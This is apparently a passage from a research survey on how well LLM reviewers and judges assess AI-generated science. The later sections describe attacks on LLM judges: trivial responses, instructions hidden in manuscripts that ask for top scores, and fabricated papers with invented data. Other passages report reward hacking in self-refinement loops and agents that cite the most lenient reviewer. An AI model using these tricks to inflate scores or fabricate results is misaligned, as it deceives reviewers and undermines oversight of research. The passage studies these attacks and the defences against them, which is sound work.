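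AI reviewers and human experts may make the same mistakes. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, both passed most of the selectively reported analyses they checked, so a high agreement rate would have meant that both had missed the same problem.

The experts in Ideation Arena judged ideas without looking up other papers, so an already published idea could seem new to them. Chen and colleagues also found that votes on overall quality closely followed how specific a proposal was. When two systems were about equally strong, experts chose the longer proposal 53% to 59% of the time, depending on the criterion, and the models did so 51% to 62% of the time. A longer proposal may be better if the extra text explains the method. But if the extra text only makes the proposal look more thorough, a shared preference for length will make experts and models agree more often without making either more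 accurate.

The other limitation is that the ICLR papers were not written for the Automated Reviewer. Signals such as recent citations can improve its agreement with human reviewers as long as authors don't add them just to raise the score. Once an AI scientist system starts adding them for that purpose, they no longer improve agreement, even though the reviewer and its published accuracy stay the same.

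Ideation Arena is closer to the conditions inside an AI scientist system because AI wrote the ideas, but the systems hadn't revised them to satisfy the 14 judges. Wang and colleagues suggest using LigBench scores as a reward for training models to generate ideas. The scores' 71% to 79% agreement with experts was measured before any such training, so experts would have to judge the trained model's ideas to check whether it still holds.

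## What happened when the chosen work was carried out or judged by experts

Agreement with human reviewers tests a judge only indirectly. A more direct test is to submit a paper the system selected to a conference, try a drug it selected on cells, or have a researcher spend three months on an idea it selected. We can use the result to evaluate the internal score only if we know how many candidates there were, who picked the ones that went forward, and how the rejected ones would have done. Most published tests leave out at least one of these, usually the last.

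### Three papers at a workshop

Lu and colleagues submitted three papers by the template-free version of The AI Scientist to an ICLR 2025 workshop called I Can't Believe It's Not Better, which welcomes negative results. The organisers had agreed to the trial, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system but not which ones. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it because they had decided beforehand to withdraw every paper. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance.

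The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Three typical submissions would have produced about two acceptances, so one acceptance is slightly disappointing, though three papers are too few to say much. Even if each paper had only a 30% chance of acceptance, at least one of the three would get in 66% of the time. The team's own researchers also reviewed the papers and judged that one met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's.

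Lu and colleagues submitted three papers to a single workshop and reported all three results. This matters because generating papers is cheap, so a developer could submit dozens and report only the acceptances. Before submission, people filtered the output at each stage. They chose the final three papers by whether the topic suited the workshop, whether the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and whether the formatting was right.

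The team argues that without this filtering the system would still have written the same papers, plus others, at a higher total cost. That is true, but a system working alone would then have to find the good papers among the others. Checking whether the code implements the idea also requires reading the code, which the Automated Reviewer is not given. The trial is decent evidence that The AI Scientist can write an acceptable workshop paper, but it provides no evidence that the system's own scores would have selected that paper.

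Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) independently evaluated the original version in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* and got much worse results. Coding errors caused 42% of the experiments to fail, and some of the others gave flawed or misleading results. The novelty check, meant to discard unoriginal ideas, accepted well-known techniques such as micro-batching, which splits a batch of training data into smaller pieces. The manuscripts had a median of five citations, and some contained invented numbers or placeholder text. Beel and colleagues still considered the system a leap forward in automating research, given how little human input it needed.

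The AI Scientist also came last in a newer comparison. In *Mechanist* (2026), which presents a rival system, three human experts scored how reliably three systems reproduced claims from 16 papers. The experts rated Mechanist highest and Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, second, and two LLM judges gave the same order. Mechanist's developers ran the comparison, so its winning margin may be inflated. Favouritism is a less likely explanation for Claude Code's lead over The AI Scientist, but the choice of language model behind each system might explain it.

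### Co-Scientist in the laboratory

In their *Nature* paper, Gottweis and colleagues report testing Co-Scientist's proposals on three biomedical problems. Experts guided the system and chose most of what went to the laboratory.

| Problem | Proposals | Who chose | Tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, first set of drugs | 30 top-ranked candidates shown to experts | Oncologists | 5 | 3 worked, 2 failed |
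| Leukaemia, drugs with no earlier evidence | A ranked list of unstated length | Domain experts | 3 | 1 worked, 2 failed |
| Leukaemia, drug combinations | Not stated | Experts reviewed the candidates | 7 | Mostly synergistic in one cell line, mixed in another |
| Liver fibrosis, drug targets | Not stated | Experts, from the top-ranked | 3 | 2 worked, 1 failed |
| Bacterial gene transfer | Not stated | Co-Scientist's own ranking | None | Top hypothesis matched an unpublished finding |

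For the first set of leukaemia drugs, the oncologists looked for candidates that act on several pathways involved in relapse and resistance to treatment. Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin reduced the viability of leukaemia cells, while pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate had little or no effect. Binimetinib had already been tested in a phase II trial in leukaemia patients, with limited success in a heavily pretreated group. Co-Scientist proposed using it earlier in treatment.

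The second set was a harder test because the system had to find drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence against this leukaemia and got no expert feedback. One of the three drugs, KIRA6, worked. In the KG-1a leukaemia line, 10 nanomolar of the drug inhibited growth by half, compared with 180 in a control line without leukaemia. That 18-fold gap is promising because a useful drug should harm cancer cells at doses that spare others. In the other three leukaemia lines, however, the figures were 144, 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so two of the four lines were less sensitive to the drug than the control cells.

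The published curves for the two failed candidates come from MOLM-13 cells, the line in which KIRA6 was weakest. The two candidates might have done better in another line, so even the count of failures is a little uncertain.

For liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver, the experts chose three of the proposed targets, all proteins that regulate gene activity. Drugs against two of them reduced fibrosis in small, laboratory-grown pieces of human liver tissue without poisoning the cells. One of these drugs, vorinostat, is already approved to treat a cancer.

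The gene-transfer problem was to explain how one family of mobile pieces of DNA, which spread antibiotic-resistance genes between bacteria, gets into so many species. Researchers had already found in unpublished experiments that the DNA is packaged in a shell that can attach to the tails of different phages (viruses that infect bacteria), which lets it enter new hosts. After two days of computation, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis proposed the same mechanism.

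Gottweis and colleagues call this validation preliminary and describe the leukaemia experiments as a viability check that cannot replace preclinical and clinical testing. A drug that kills cells in a dish may not reach an effective concentration in a patient.

### How much credit the tournament deserves

Excluding combinations, six of the eleven tested drugs and targets worked. Pooling them is crude because the tests differed, but doing so gives a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 83% for the success rate. Even a higher rate wouldn't show whether high-ranked hypotheses succeed more often than low-ranked ones, because the *Nature* paper gives no success rate for the low-ranked ones. Some drugs will slow leukaemia cells in a dish at a high enough dose, regardless of their tournament rank.

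The experts may also deserve much of the credit. The oncologists picked five drugs out of thirty by their own criteria, and might have picked the same five from an unranked list of everything the system proposed. The tournament's contribution would then be shortening the list to thirty, which saves experts time. That saving could be considerable, since the final review and selection in the drug-combination study took an expert roughly three hours. But a tournament can be useful for saving time without being accurate enough to replace an expert's judgement.

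In a fair test, the laboratory would try high-ranked and low-ranked drugs without knowing which were which. If half of the high-ranked drugs worked and a fifth of the low-ranked ones did, the laboratory would need about 40 drugs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which seems affordable for cell experiments like these.

The gene transfer case comes closest to testing the ranking, because no expert picked the hypothesis from the list. But it is a single question, and people chose it knowing it had an interesting answer. It would also help to know how many hypotheses in the pool contained the idea about phage tails. If half did, a random ranking would have put that idea first half the time.

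Gottweis and colleagues tested parts of the system separately, using automated scores and questions with known answers. The Ranking agent ranked high-quality hypotheses more accurately, and with less position bias, when prompted to hold a debate than when prompted to make a simple comparison. The Evolution agent raised precision on GPQA, the science question set described earlier, from 70.9% to 75.4%. These results support the individual components, but the main text doesn't describe any run in which random choice or a plain score replaced the tournament.

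One of the tests also suggests that the tournament's inputs were weak. The judge reads the Reflection agent's reviews, so the team measured how often a correct solution got a better review than an incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%. On GPQA, this happened 62.9% of the time, or 63.4% with feedback from the Meta-review agent. On the team's own dataset, feedback raised the rate from 52.1% to 59.7%. These tests used Gemini 2.0 models, and newer ones are probably better. The reviews were better at checking novelty once the agent could search the literature. Its average novelty score for ideas that were already published fell from 6.14 out of 10 to 2.38.

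### Complete papers from Co-Scientist

In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (August 2026), Schmidgall and a large Google team extended Co-Scientist to running experiments and writing papers. Some of the results came from real equipment. The system tailored recipes for growing three semiconductors one molecular layer thick, and each grew on the first attempt. It also designed a route to an MXene, a type of layered material. The route produced a material with a similar structure, but the team has not yet confirmed how its atoms are arranged.

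The team then ran a double-blind study in which 30 domain experts wrote 450 reviews of papers that the system had generated from start to finish. The abstract reports that Co-Scientist's "reliability modules" reduced hallucination and plagiarism and improved research safety, but it does not give the size of these effects.

These would be useful gains, since people found invented numbers and inaccurate citations, among other faults, in The AI Scientist's papers. A system also has a fair chance of catching such faults in its own work, because software can check whether a citation exists and compare a passage with published text. The abstract includes no claim that the modules made the findings more correct or important. A paper free of plagiarism and hallucination could still be about a bad idea, so the study supports using internal checks to remove certain faults, but not using internal scores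 to find the best research.

### Ideas before and after a hundred hours of work

Selecting research ideas by score relies on the assumption that ideas which look good will turn out well. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this assumption with a randomised experiment in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. They gave each of 43 recruited researchers one natural language processing idea to carry out. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The researchers didn't know the source of their idea. They could change experimental details, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method.

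Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the idea and writing a short paper. Then 58 experts, with access to the papers and code, wrote 181 blind reviews. An earlier group of experts had scored the same ideas before they were carried out, so the team could compare the two sets of ratings. All ratings below are out of 10.

| Rating | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after | Extra fall for AI ideas |
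|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 |

The AI ideas started ahead of the human ideas on all four measures and finished behind on all four. Their scores fell more than the human ideas' scores, and this difference is statistically significant for every measure. The human ideas' final lead is not significant if each idea counts as one observation. It is significant for most measures if each review counts separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent. It is therefore safer to conclude that the AI ideas lost their early lead than that they ended up worse.

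Poorer execution doesn't seem to explain the fall. The researchers spent less time on the AI ideas, about 94 hours compared with 113, but the reviewers rated both groups almost the same for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. The people carrying out AI ideas also said they were slightly more familiar with their topics.

A tournament had helped choose the AI ideas. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which describes how studies of research ideation build on one another, the agent used 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a Swiss tournament, which pairs entries with similar records in each round. The winner's curse could explain why human experts' scores for these ideas later fell only if the same misleading features had raised both the experts' scores and the rankings by the model that ran the tournament. Otherwise,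 the model's errors in favor of the winning ideas would not have inflated the experts' earlier scores.

The tournament may well have favored ideas that sound better than they are. Ideas written by a language model may also sound better than they are without any ranking, because the model is good at describing a method persuasively and has never had to make one work. To separate these explanations, someone would also have to carry out ideas that lost in the tournament.

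Si and colleagues found that experts' scores before and after the ideas were carried out were weakly correlated in most cases. For the excitement of AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative, though with only 24 AI ideas the negative sign could be chance. The studies of agreement in the previous section measured LLM judges against expert votes on unexecuted ideas. If those votes barely predict how an idea turns out, a judge that reproduced them perfectly would do no better.

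The study is limited because its ideas came from a 2024 model and one field, and people had scoped them to fit into three months. Newer models probably generate better ideas, though their bad ones may be no easier to spot.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* recounts one remedy that Si and colleagues propose, which is to train a proxy on the results of ideas that people have executed. The score would still be a proxy, but it would no longer simply reproduce the errors in experts' first impressions. Collecting enough data would be difficult, because the 43 projects took more than 4,400 hours of skilled work and would make a tiny training set. Agents could produce results with less human labor, but they would have to execute the ideas well enough for a failure to be informative.

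### Agents on unpublished research questions

Agents can now do much of that execution. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when tabular data has shifted away from the data a model was trained on. The agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate GPU budget for each question. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

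The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had successfully handled all of the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and extensive debugging, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early approaches. But they dropped those hypotheses after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data, then wrote up negative results with too little evidence to support them. One author called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no signal could work.

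The agents also had AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. This reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision across the two projects. It raised many of the faults that the human authors later found most serious, but listed them among minor complaints. Its verdict was mostly "weak reject", while the humans were much harsher.

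Here the internal score was roughly right, but the research still didn't become good. The agents responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again with better data or a different approach. Neither agent fundamentally changed direction after the first day, even though both ended with more than half of their model budget unspent. A review can identify a paper's weaknesses without providing a better idea, and revising the same draft ten times is a poor way to find one.

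The agents also had access to outside reviewing tools, which gave conflicting verdicts. The most lenient, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts that the other tools criticised heavily. Both agents gave that recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports. A system with several judges needs a rule, fixed in advance, for handling disagreements, or it can settle on the most favourable judge.

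Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software. GPT-5.6 Sol found a real dataset with the right kind of shift, which the first agent had mostly worked without, but its experiments were still too small and its paper contributed nothing new. The AI reviewer rejected its drafts too.

Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. The team discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. It released the reviews and logs so that others can check the verdicts, and it plans further runs with newer models.

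The results are too limited to show that the AI reviewer is accurate. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well on these papers. Testing whether the AI reviewer can recognise good work would require some agent-produced papers that the experts accept.

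## Experiments that set out to fool LLM reviewers and judges

The AI reviewer that rejected the agents' NeurIPS papers was judging honest attempts at research, but other researchers have tested LLM judges by trying to get scores that the work didn't deserve. They either leave the work unchanged or submit something worthless, so a high score points to a fault in the judge.

These experiments exploit three weaknesses. An LLM judge may respond to surface features, such as a confident opening or a very large claimed improvement. It may follow instructions in the document it is assessing. It may also be unable to check claims against the data, in which case even a careful reading won't expose a false result. A defence against one weakness often doesn't protect against the others.

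### Answers with no content

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes an early test of a program that gave the same irrelevant answer to every question. The program achieved an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model chooses between two answers, and scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where a model grades each answer. In a tournament, an 86.5% win rate would correspond to a lead of about 320 Elo points. The win rate was this high even after AlpacaEval corrected for judges' preference for long answers, because the program's answer exploited a different weakness. The result is two years old, and newer judges may well reject that particular answer.

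*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on an easier task. Each judge received a question, the correct answer and a response, and only had to decide whether the response matched the correct answer. The team tried ten trivial responses, including single punctuation marks and stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one. Across five sets of questions, the average approval rate for these responses was 14.6% for GPT-4o, 12.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. An attacker would use whichever response works best, and the best one against Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 57.7% of the time on one set.

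Judges with this weakness can still agree well with people on ordinary responses. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, approved 66.8% of the trivial responses, but its Cohen's kappa with human graders on ordinary responses was 0.88, close to GPT-4o's 0.90. Agreement studies use genuine attempts to solve the problem, so they don't show how a judge grades a response that isn't an attempt.

Zhao and colleagues then trained a more robust judge from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, using 160,000 graded responses plus 20,000 that they had cut off after the first sentence and labelled as wrong. The new judge approved only 0.1% of the trivial responses on average and 2.9% in the worst case, and it agreed with people as well as GPT-4o did. Most of the drop in the average came from training on the graded responses. The original model approved 12.6% on average, and a version trained on the graded responses alone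 approved 1.1%. The truncated responses mainly helped with the worst case, which was 11.5% without them. All of these approval rates are for a fixed list of ten responses, which is easier to resist than an attacker who keeps looking for new ones.

Simpler remedies were less reliable. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average false approval rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the prompt worked much better in mathematics, where it cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 87.6% to zero on a set of school arithmetic problems. This may be because a judge that sees the question starts solving it, then approves its own solution instead of the response. On general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and judges often need to see those questions to assess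 an answer.

A judge that is no longer fooled by trivial responses can still approve wrong answers. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), a hardened judge made 94% fewer false approvals during training runs, and the wrong answers it still approved were coherent but incorrect mathematics.

### Instructions hidden in manuscripts

An author can hide text in a PDF that people don't notice but software passes to the language model. The model receives the reviewing instructions and the paper as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. In July 2025, *Nature* and other news outlets reported that some preprints contained hidden requests for a favourable review. According to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), ICLR's 2026 policy classifies such hidden instructions as research misconduct.

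In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) hid instructions in 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022 and had GPT-5-mini review them. A general request for a positive review raised the average rating only from 6.86 to 7.21 and hardly changed which strengths and weaknesses the reviews discussed. Repeating the request up to nine times made no real difference.

More specific requests worked better. When the hidden text asked for the highest possible score, GPT-5-mini gave it to 30% of the papers, none of which had received that score before. When the hidden text asked for less criticism, 30% of the reviews listed only one weakness. The older GPT-4o-mini complied more often, in 57% of cases when asked for the highest score and in up to 81% when asked for less criticism.

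The general request may have had a small effect partly because GPT-5-mini was already lenient. Without any hidden text, it rated 479 of the 500 rejected ICLR papers high enough for acceptance, by a threshold the team had derived from human scores. An attacker can't gain much from a judge that already accepts nearly everything, so a small change in score isn't evidence of good judgement.

Models also vary widely in how far they follow hidden instructions. Li and colleagues tested 12 models from five companies on 898 papers, with one instruction at the start of each. The instruction raised a substantial fraction of the low-scoring papers to acceptance-level ratings, but this fraction varied sharply between model families. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025) reports that, in a test of 13 models on 200 papers, the most effective attacks flipped up to 86% of decisions in open models.

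Two tests report average scores out of ten for the same papers with and without the hidden text. *SafeReview* (Xin, Weng and colleagues, 2026) used 100 papers from ICLR 2025. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Sakana AI, used 50 rejected papers and included the Automated Reviewer from The AI Scientist among the systems it tested.

| Reviewer | Test | Without hidden text | With hidden text | Change |
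|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Xin and colleagues | 4.23 | 8.49 | +4.26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Xin and colleagues | 5.55 | 7.01 | +1.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Xin and colleagues | 6.76 | 8.17 | +1.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Xin and colleagues | 6.68 | 7.28 | +0.60 |
| DeepReviewer-14B | Xin and colleagues | 5.38 | 5.69 | +0.31 |
| Automated Reviewer | Teo and colleagues | 6.68 | 8.00 | +1.32 |
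| AgentReview | Teo and colleagues | 5.68 | 6.11 | +0.43 |
| Multi-Layered Review | Teo and colleagues | 6.44 | 6.70 | +0.26 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking went from the lowest average in its group to the highest. The small changes at the bottom of each group are weak evidence that those reviewers resist hidden instructions. AgentReview, which simulates a review process with several agents, nearly always gives scores between 4 and 6, so its scores could not change much. When GPT-4.1 estimated scores from the text of AgentReview's reviews alone, the hidden instructions raised the estimate by 1.68 points.

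Teo and colleagues' system, Multi-Layered Review, reads the paper in three passes and writes its review only in the last one. It detected the hidden text in 8 of the 50 papers and mostly treated it as a serious ethical violation. The average change in score therefore probably combines a few large drops with many increases. If the score fell by three points for those eight papers, it must have risen by an average of almost 0.9 for the other 42.

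### Defences against hidden instructions

Multi-Layered Review receives each PDF as both text and page images, and the hidden instruction appears only in the text. Teo and colleagues think this mismatch helped the system detect the manipulation. It did so in only eight of 50 cases, but ordinary software could compare the two versions of every paper and flag any text that isn't visible on the page. Detection would then depend much less on the language model.

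A meta-reviewer may also help. In the Automated Reviewer, it receives only the individual reviews, so the instruction hidden in the manuscript can't reach it unless a review repeats it. The meta-reviewer can therefore include any real weaknesses that the reviews still mention.

The written reviews provide some evidence of this. The score GPT-4.1 estimated from the review text rose by only 0.72 points for the Automated Reviewer, compared with 2.42 for LLM-Review, a simpler system with no meta-reviewer. But the Automated Reviewer's own score rose by 1.32 points, probably because the reviews it merges already contain inflated scores. A system that filters papers by the score would get little protection, while one that uses the written criticism to revise papers might get more.

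Teo and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively. They also suggest that the Automated Reviewer's form helped, because it has a separate limitations section that the hidden text didn't target. The two systems differ in other ways too, so a better test would merge the same reviews with and without a meta-reviewer.

Xin and colleagues tried to train a reviewer, DeepReviewer-14B, to resist hidden instructions in papers. They first trained a small model to write such instructions, rewarding it for each increase in the reviewer's score. They then trained the reviewer to give an attacked paper the same review it had given the clean version, and repeated both steps so that the reviewer kept facing new attacks. In tests on 1,286 ICLR papers, the trained reviewer accepted significantly fewer manipulated papers than the original reviewer did, and its rankings were closer to the human scores than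 those of the other defences.

DeepReviewer-14B had seemed fairly safe because fixed instructions raised its review scores by only 0.31 points. Attacks written by a trained model were more dangerous, and they also worked on Gemini models and GPT-5.4, which the attacker had never trained against. A reviewer that resists a known list of instructions may therefore still be easy to manipulate.

The training is limited, as Xin and colleagues acknowledge, because it teaches the reviewer to ignore the hidden text and doesn't try to improve the review itself. If the reviewer would have accepted a bad paper without hidden text, it learns to accept the manipulated version too.

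When an AI scientist system reviews its own manuscripts, no outside author can hide instructions in them. But the system also reads outside papers to check whether an idea is new or find evidence for a hypothesis. Zhu and colleagues point out that web pages and retrieved data can carry hidden instructions too. Such instructions could in principle make an idea look original or a hypothesis look well supported, but these experiments manipulated only the paper under review.

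### Papers with invented results

A fabricated paper can fool a reviewer that can't check its results, even without hidden text. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) adapted the writing prompts of The AI Scientist and removed the experiments. Their GPT-5 agent invented data for a given topic, plotted it and wrote a complete paper. It used one of five strategies, or all five together, to make the paper more convincing.

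Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed each paper, and the team averaged their overall scores. The team used 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions to set two acceptance thresholds. The strict threshold, 7, was meant to accept the same share of real submissions as the conference did, about 32%. The lenient threshold, 6.67, was the score above which a real paper had at least an even chance of acceptance.

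| Strategy | Accepted at strict threshold | Accepted at lenient threshold | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large claimed improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Comparisons chosen to favour the method | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Elaborate invented statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| A proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
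| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

The 82% figure uses the lenient threshold. Even at the strict threshold, the fabricated papers did at least as well as real submissions under every strategy. No fabricated paper had evidence behind it, so the gap between 32% and 67% comes from what the papers claimed and how they presented it. Claiming enormous improvements worked best, though such claims might seem the most suspicious.

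Reviewers often recommended acceptance even after raising integrity concerns. When o3 raised one, it still gave the paper an acceptance-level score 26% to 52% of the time, depending on the strategy. For o4-mini, the model behind the current Automated Reviewer, the figure was at least 50% and reached 100% for three strategies. But o4-mini raised concerns about fewer than one paper in ten, so its percentages are based on only a few papers.

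An overall score lets a paper's strengths outweigh a suspicion of fabrication, although a paper with invented results has no value, however well written. Jiang and colleagues suggest requiring a senior reviewer's approval before accepting a flagged paper. This would help, but at the strict threshold it would still let through at least 27% of the papers that claimed very large improvements, because the reviewers flagged too few of them.

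The team also asked the reviewers explicitly to look for fabrication and quote their evidence. On a set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, the share with at least one concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted at the strict threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. The reviewers therefore raised concerns about more papers without becoming stricter. Some of the extra acceptances may have been deserved, since these figures combine real and fabricated papers.

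o3 was the best at detecting fabricated papers, with 67% accuracy where guessing would give 50%. It caught 82% of the fabricated papers but also flagged 45% of the real ones. If one paper in ten were fabricated, about one flag in six would be correct. When its only task was to detect fabrication, o3 caught 98% of the fabricated papers but flagged 84% of the real ones. The other two models scored between 45% and 56% on both versions of the task.

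### Checking a paper against itself and against the data

More careful reading can find some faults. Teo and colleagues inserted 1,164 contradictions into copies of 257 published papers, then counted how many each review system detected. Multi-Layered Review detected more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a paper's main claims, about four times as many as the next best system. Part of this gain came from using Claude instead of an OpenAI model, but the three-pass design also contributed a good deal.

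The team also tested the systems on withdrawn papers whose authors had explained what was wrong, and these real errors were harder to find. Multi-Layered Review identified the stated error in 16% of the papers, and the Automated Reviewer in 9%. Counting similar concerns as well raised the figures to 26% and 14%. Most of these papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, but the systems were designed for machine learning, so the systems may do better on machine learning papers.

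A model that invents a result can also write the table, plot and discussion to match, and a reviewer who looks for contradictions will then find none. The only reliable test is to compare the paper with what happened in the experiment.

A conference reviewer usually can't check a paper against the code, logs and raw results behind it, but an AI scientist system has these records. It could give them to the reviewer, or have a separate program rerun part of the experiment and compare the numbers with those in the paper. Jiang and colleagues excluded reviewers that run code because they wanted to test the ordinary kind, so their experiment doesn't measure how well this would work. Such checks seem the most promising defence against invented results, provided the system that wrote the paper can't also edit the records.

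### Whether a research system would find these attacks

The researchers who designed these attacks were deliberately looking for ways to get undeserved high scores. Jiang and colleagues told their agent to fabricate, and Xin and colleagues gave their attacking model examples of known kinds of attack. The experiments show that a determined person can get such scores, but not that an AI scientist system working on an ordinary research question would get them by itself.

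Some attacks seem much easier to produce by accident than others. A system that is only trying to improve a paper could easily exaggerate an improvement in its results, but it would be odd for it to add a hidden instruction to the reviewer. People have already found invented numbers in papers by The AI Scientist, although nobody had told it to fabricate them. A system that kept only its highest-scoring papers would tend to favour such mistakes.

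Jiang and colleagues also gave their agent no feedback from the reviewers. A system that sees its scores and revises could learn which claims raise them, so the acceptance rates in their table may underestimate how often such a system could get papers accepted. Something similar happened to Zhao and colleagues, who first noticed the trivial responses that fooled GPT-4o and the other judges when a model they were training against an LLM judge began to produce them unprompted.

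## Experiments in which systems revise or train against a reviewer

When a system revises its work to raise a judge's score, the score may rise without the work getting better, even if nobody is trying to cheat. Experiments on this are therefore most informative when someone outside the revision loop also scores the work.

### Essays rewritten for a judge

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) built a small version of the loop. A language model rewrote each of 23 human-written college application essays five times. A second copy of the same model scored every draft from 1 to 10 against a rubric and suggested improvements. The model was GPT-3.5 in some runs and GPT-4 in others. Three paid annotators with humanities backgrounds also scored each draft by the same rubric, and no annotator saw two drafts from the same series.

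With GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the annotators' and levelled off, while the annotators' scores fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only part of the rubric where both saw steady improvement. For depth, detail and style, the annotators' scores stopped improving after the first rewrite or fell later. This makes sense, because a model and a person are more likely to agree on whether a comma is misplaced than on whether writing is vivid.

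The team also had a separate copy of GPT-3.5 score each draft without seeing the earlier drafts or feedback. Its scores stayed close to the annotators', so GPT-3.5 could judge these essays reasonably well, and the inflation came from scoring them with the earlier conversation in view.

The gap between the judge's scores and the annotators' depended most on whether the writer and the judge saw the same history. The researchers showed each of them either one or three earlier rounds. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores diverged from the annotators', and more so with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

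Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads the two copies of the model, writer and judge, to misread the rubric in the same way. If the judge were instead giving credit for following advice it remembered, it should also have inflated its scores when it had seen three rounds and the writer only one. The experiment detected no such inflation, but with 23 essays in each setting, it could have missed a smaller gap.

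GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and the annotators' ratings of its essays were rising by the end. Both models are now old, and the experiment used college essays rather than research papers. A simple remedy is to give each draft to a fresh copy of the judge. The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer already works this way, because it receives only the manuscript. But a fresh copy still has the same preferences, and a system that keeps revising can learn to satisfy them.

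### Papers revised and resubmitted

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, simulated several rounds of a conference at which language models write, review and revise papers. They took 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR, ten on each of ten topics, and had a research agent write counterparts from the same keywords. The agent searched the literature, picked an idea, planned experiments and wrote the paper. It predicted the results rather than run the experiments, which would have taken too long.

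A review agent based on AgentReview then assessed all 200 papers. One model, DeepSeek-R1, played three reviewers, the authors who replied to them, and the area chair. The software accepted papers with an average score of at least 6. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the rejected papers in response to their reviews and resubmitted them, and the cycle ran for up to six rounds.

In the first round, the LLM-written papers averaged 6.21 and the human papers 5.94. Because both averages were close to the cut-off, this small difference led the agent to accept 78% of the LLM-written papers but only 49% of the human ones. GPT-4o and a small Gemini model also scored the LLM-written papers higher on the three topics where the team tried them, so DeepSeek-R1 was not just favouring text from its own family of models.

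Human annotators mostly disagreed with the review agent. The team showed two annotators each of the 15 pairs of papers with the largest score gaps in favour of the LLM-written paper, without telling them which was which. The annotators preferred the human paper in 17 of 30 judgements and the LLM-written one in 10, with three ties, even though the team had removed the figures and appendices from the human papers to disguise them. The sample is too small to show that people prefer the human papers. The agent's errors are also likely to be largest on these pairs, so it probably does better on the rest.

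Some of the gap between the scores of human and LLM-written papers comes from style. After a model reworded 40% of the text of human papers without changing the content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, almost as much as the whole gap. The LLM-written papers were shorter and used a more varied vocabulary, and rewording moved the human papers in that direction.

The review agent scored human-written papers most harshly when they were about problems such as bias, risk, adversarial attacks and the limitations of a method. Human-written papers with more negative words in the abstract tended to score lower. LLM-written papers with more negative words tended to score higher, but their abstracts were still positive in tone. The agent may therefore penalize negative framing more than negative subjects. The word count is a crude measure because the list of negative words includes "gap",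 "challenging" and "sparsity".

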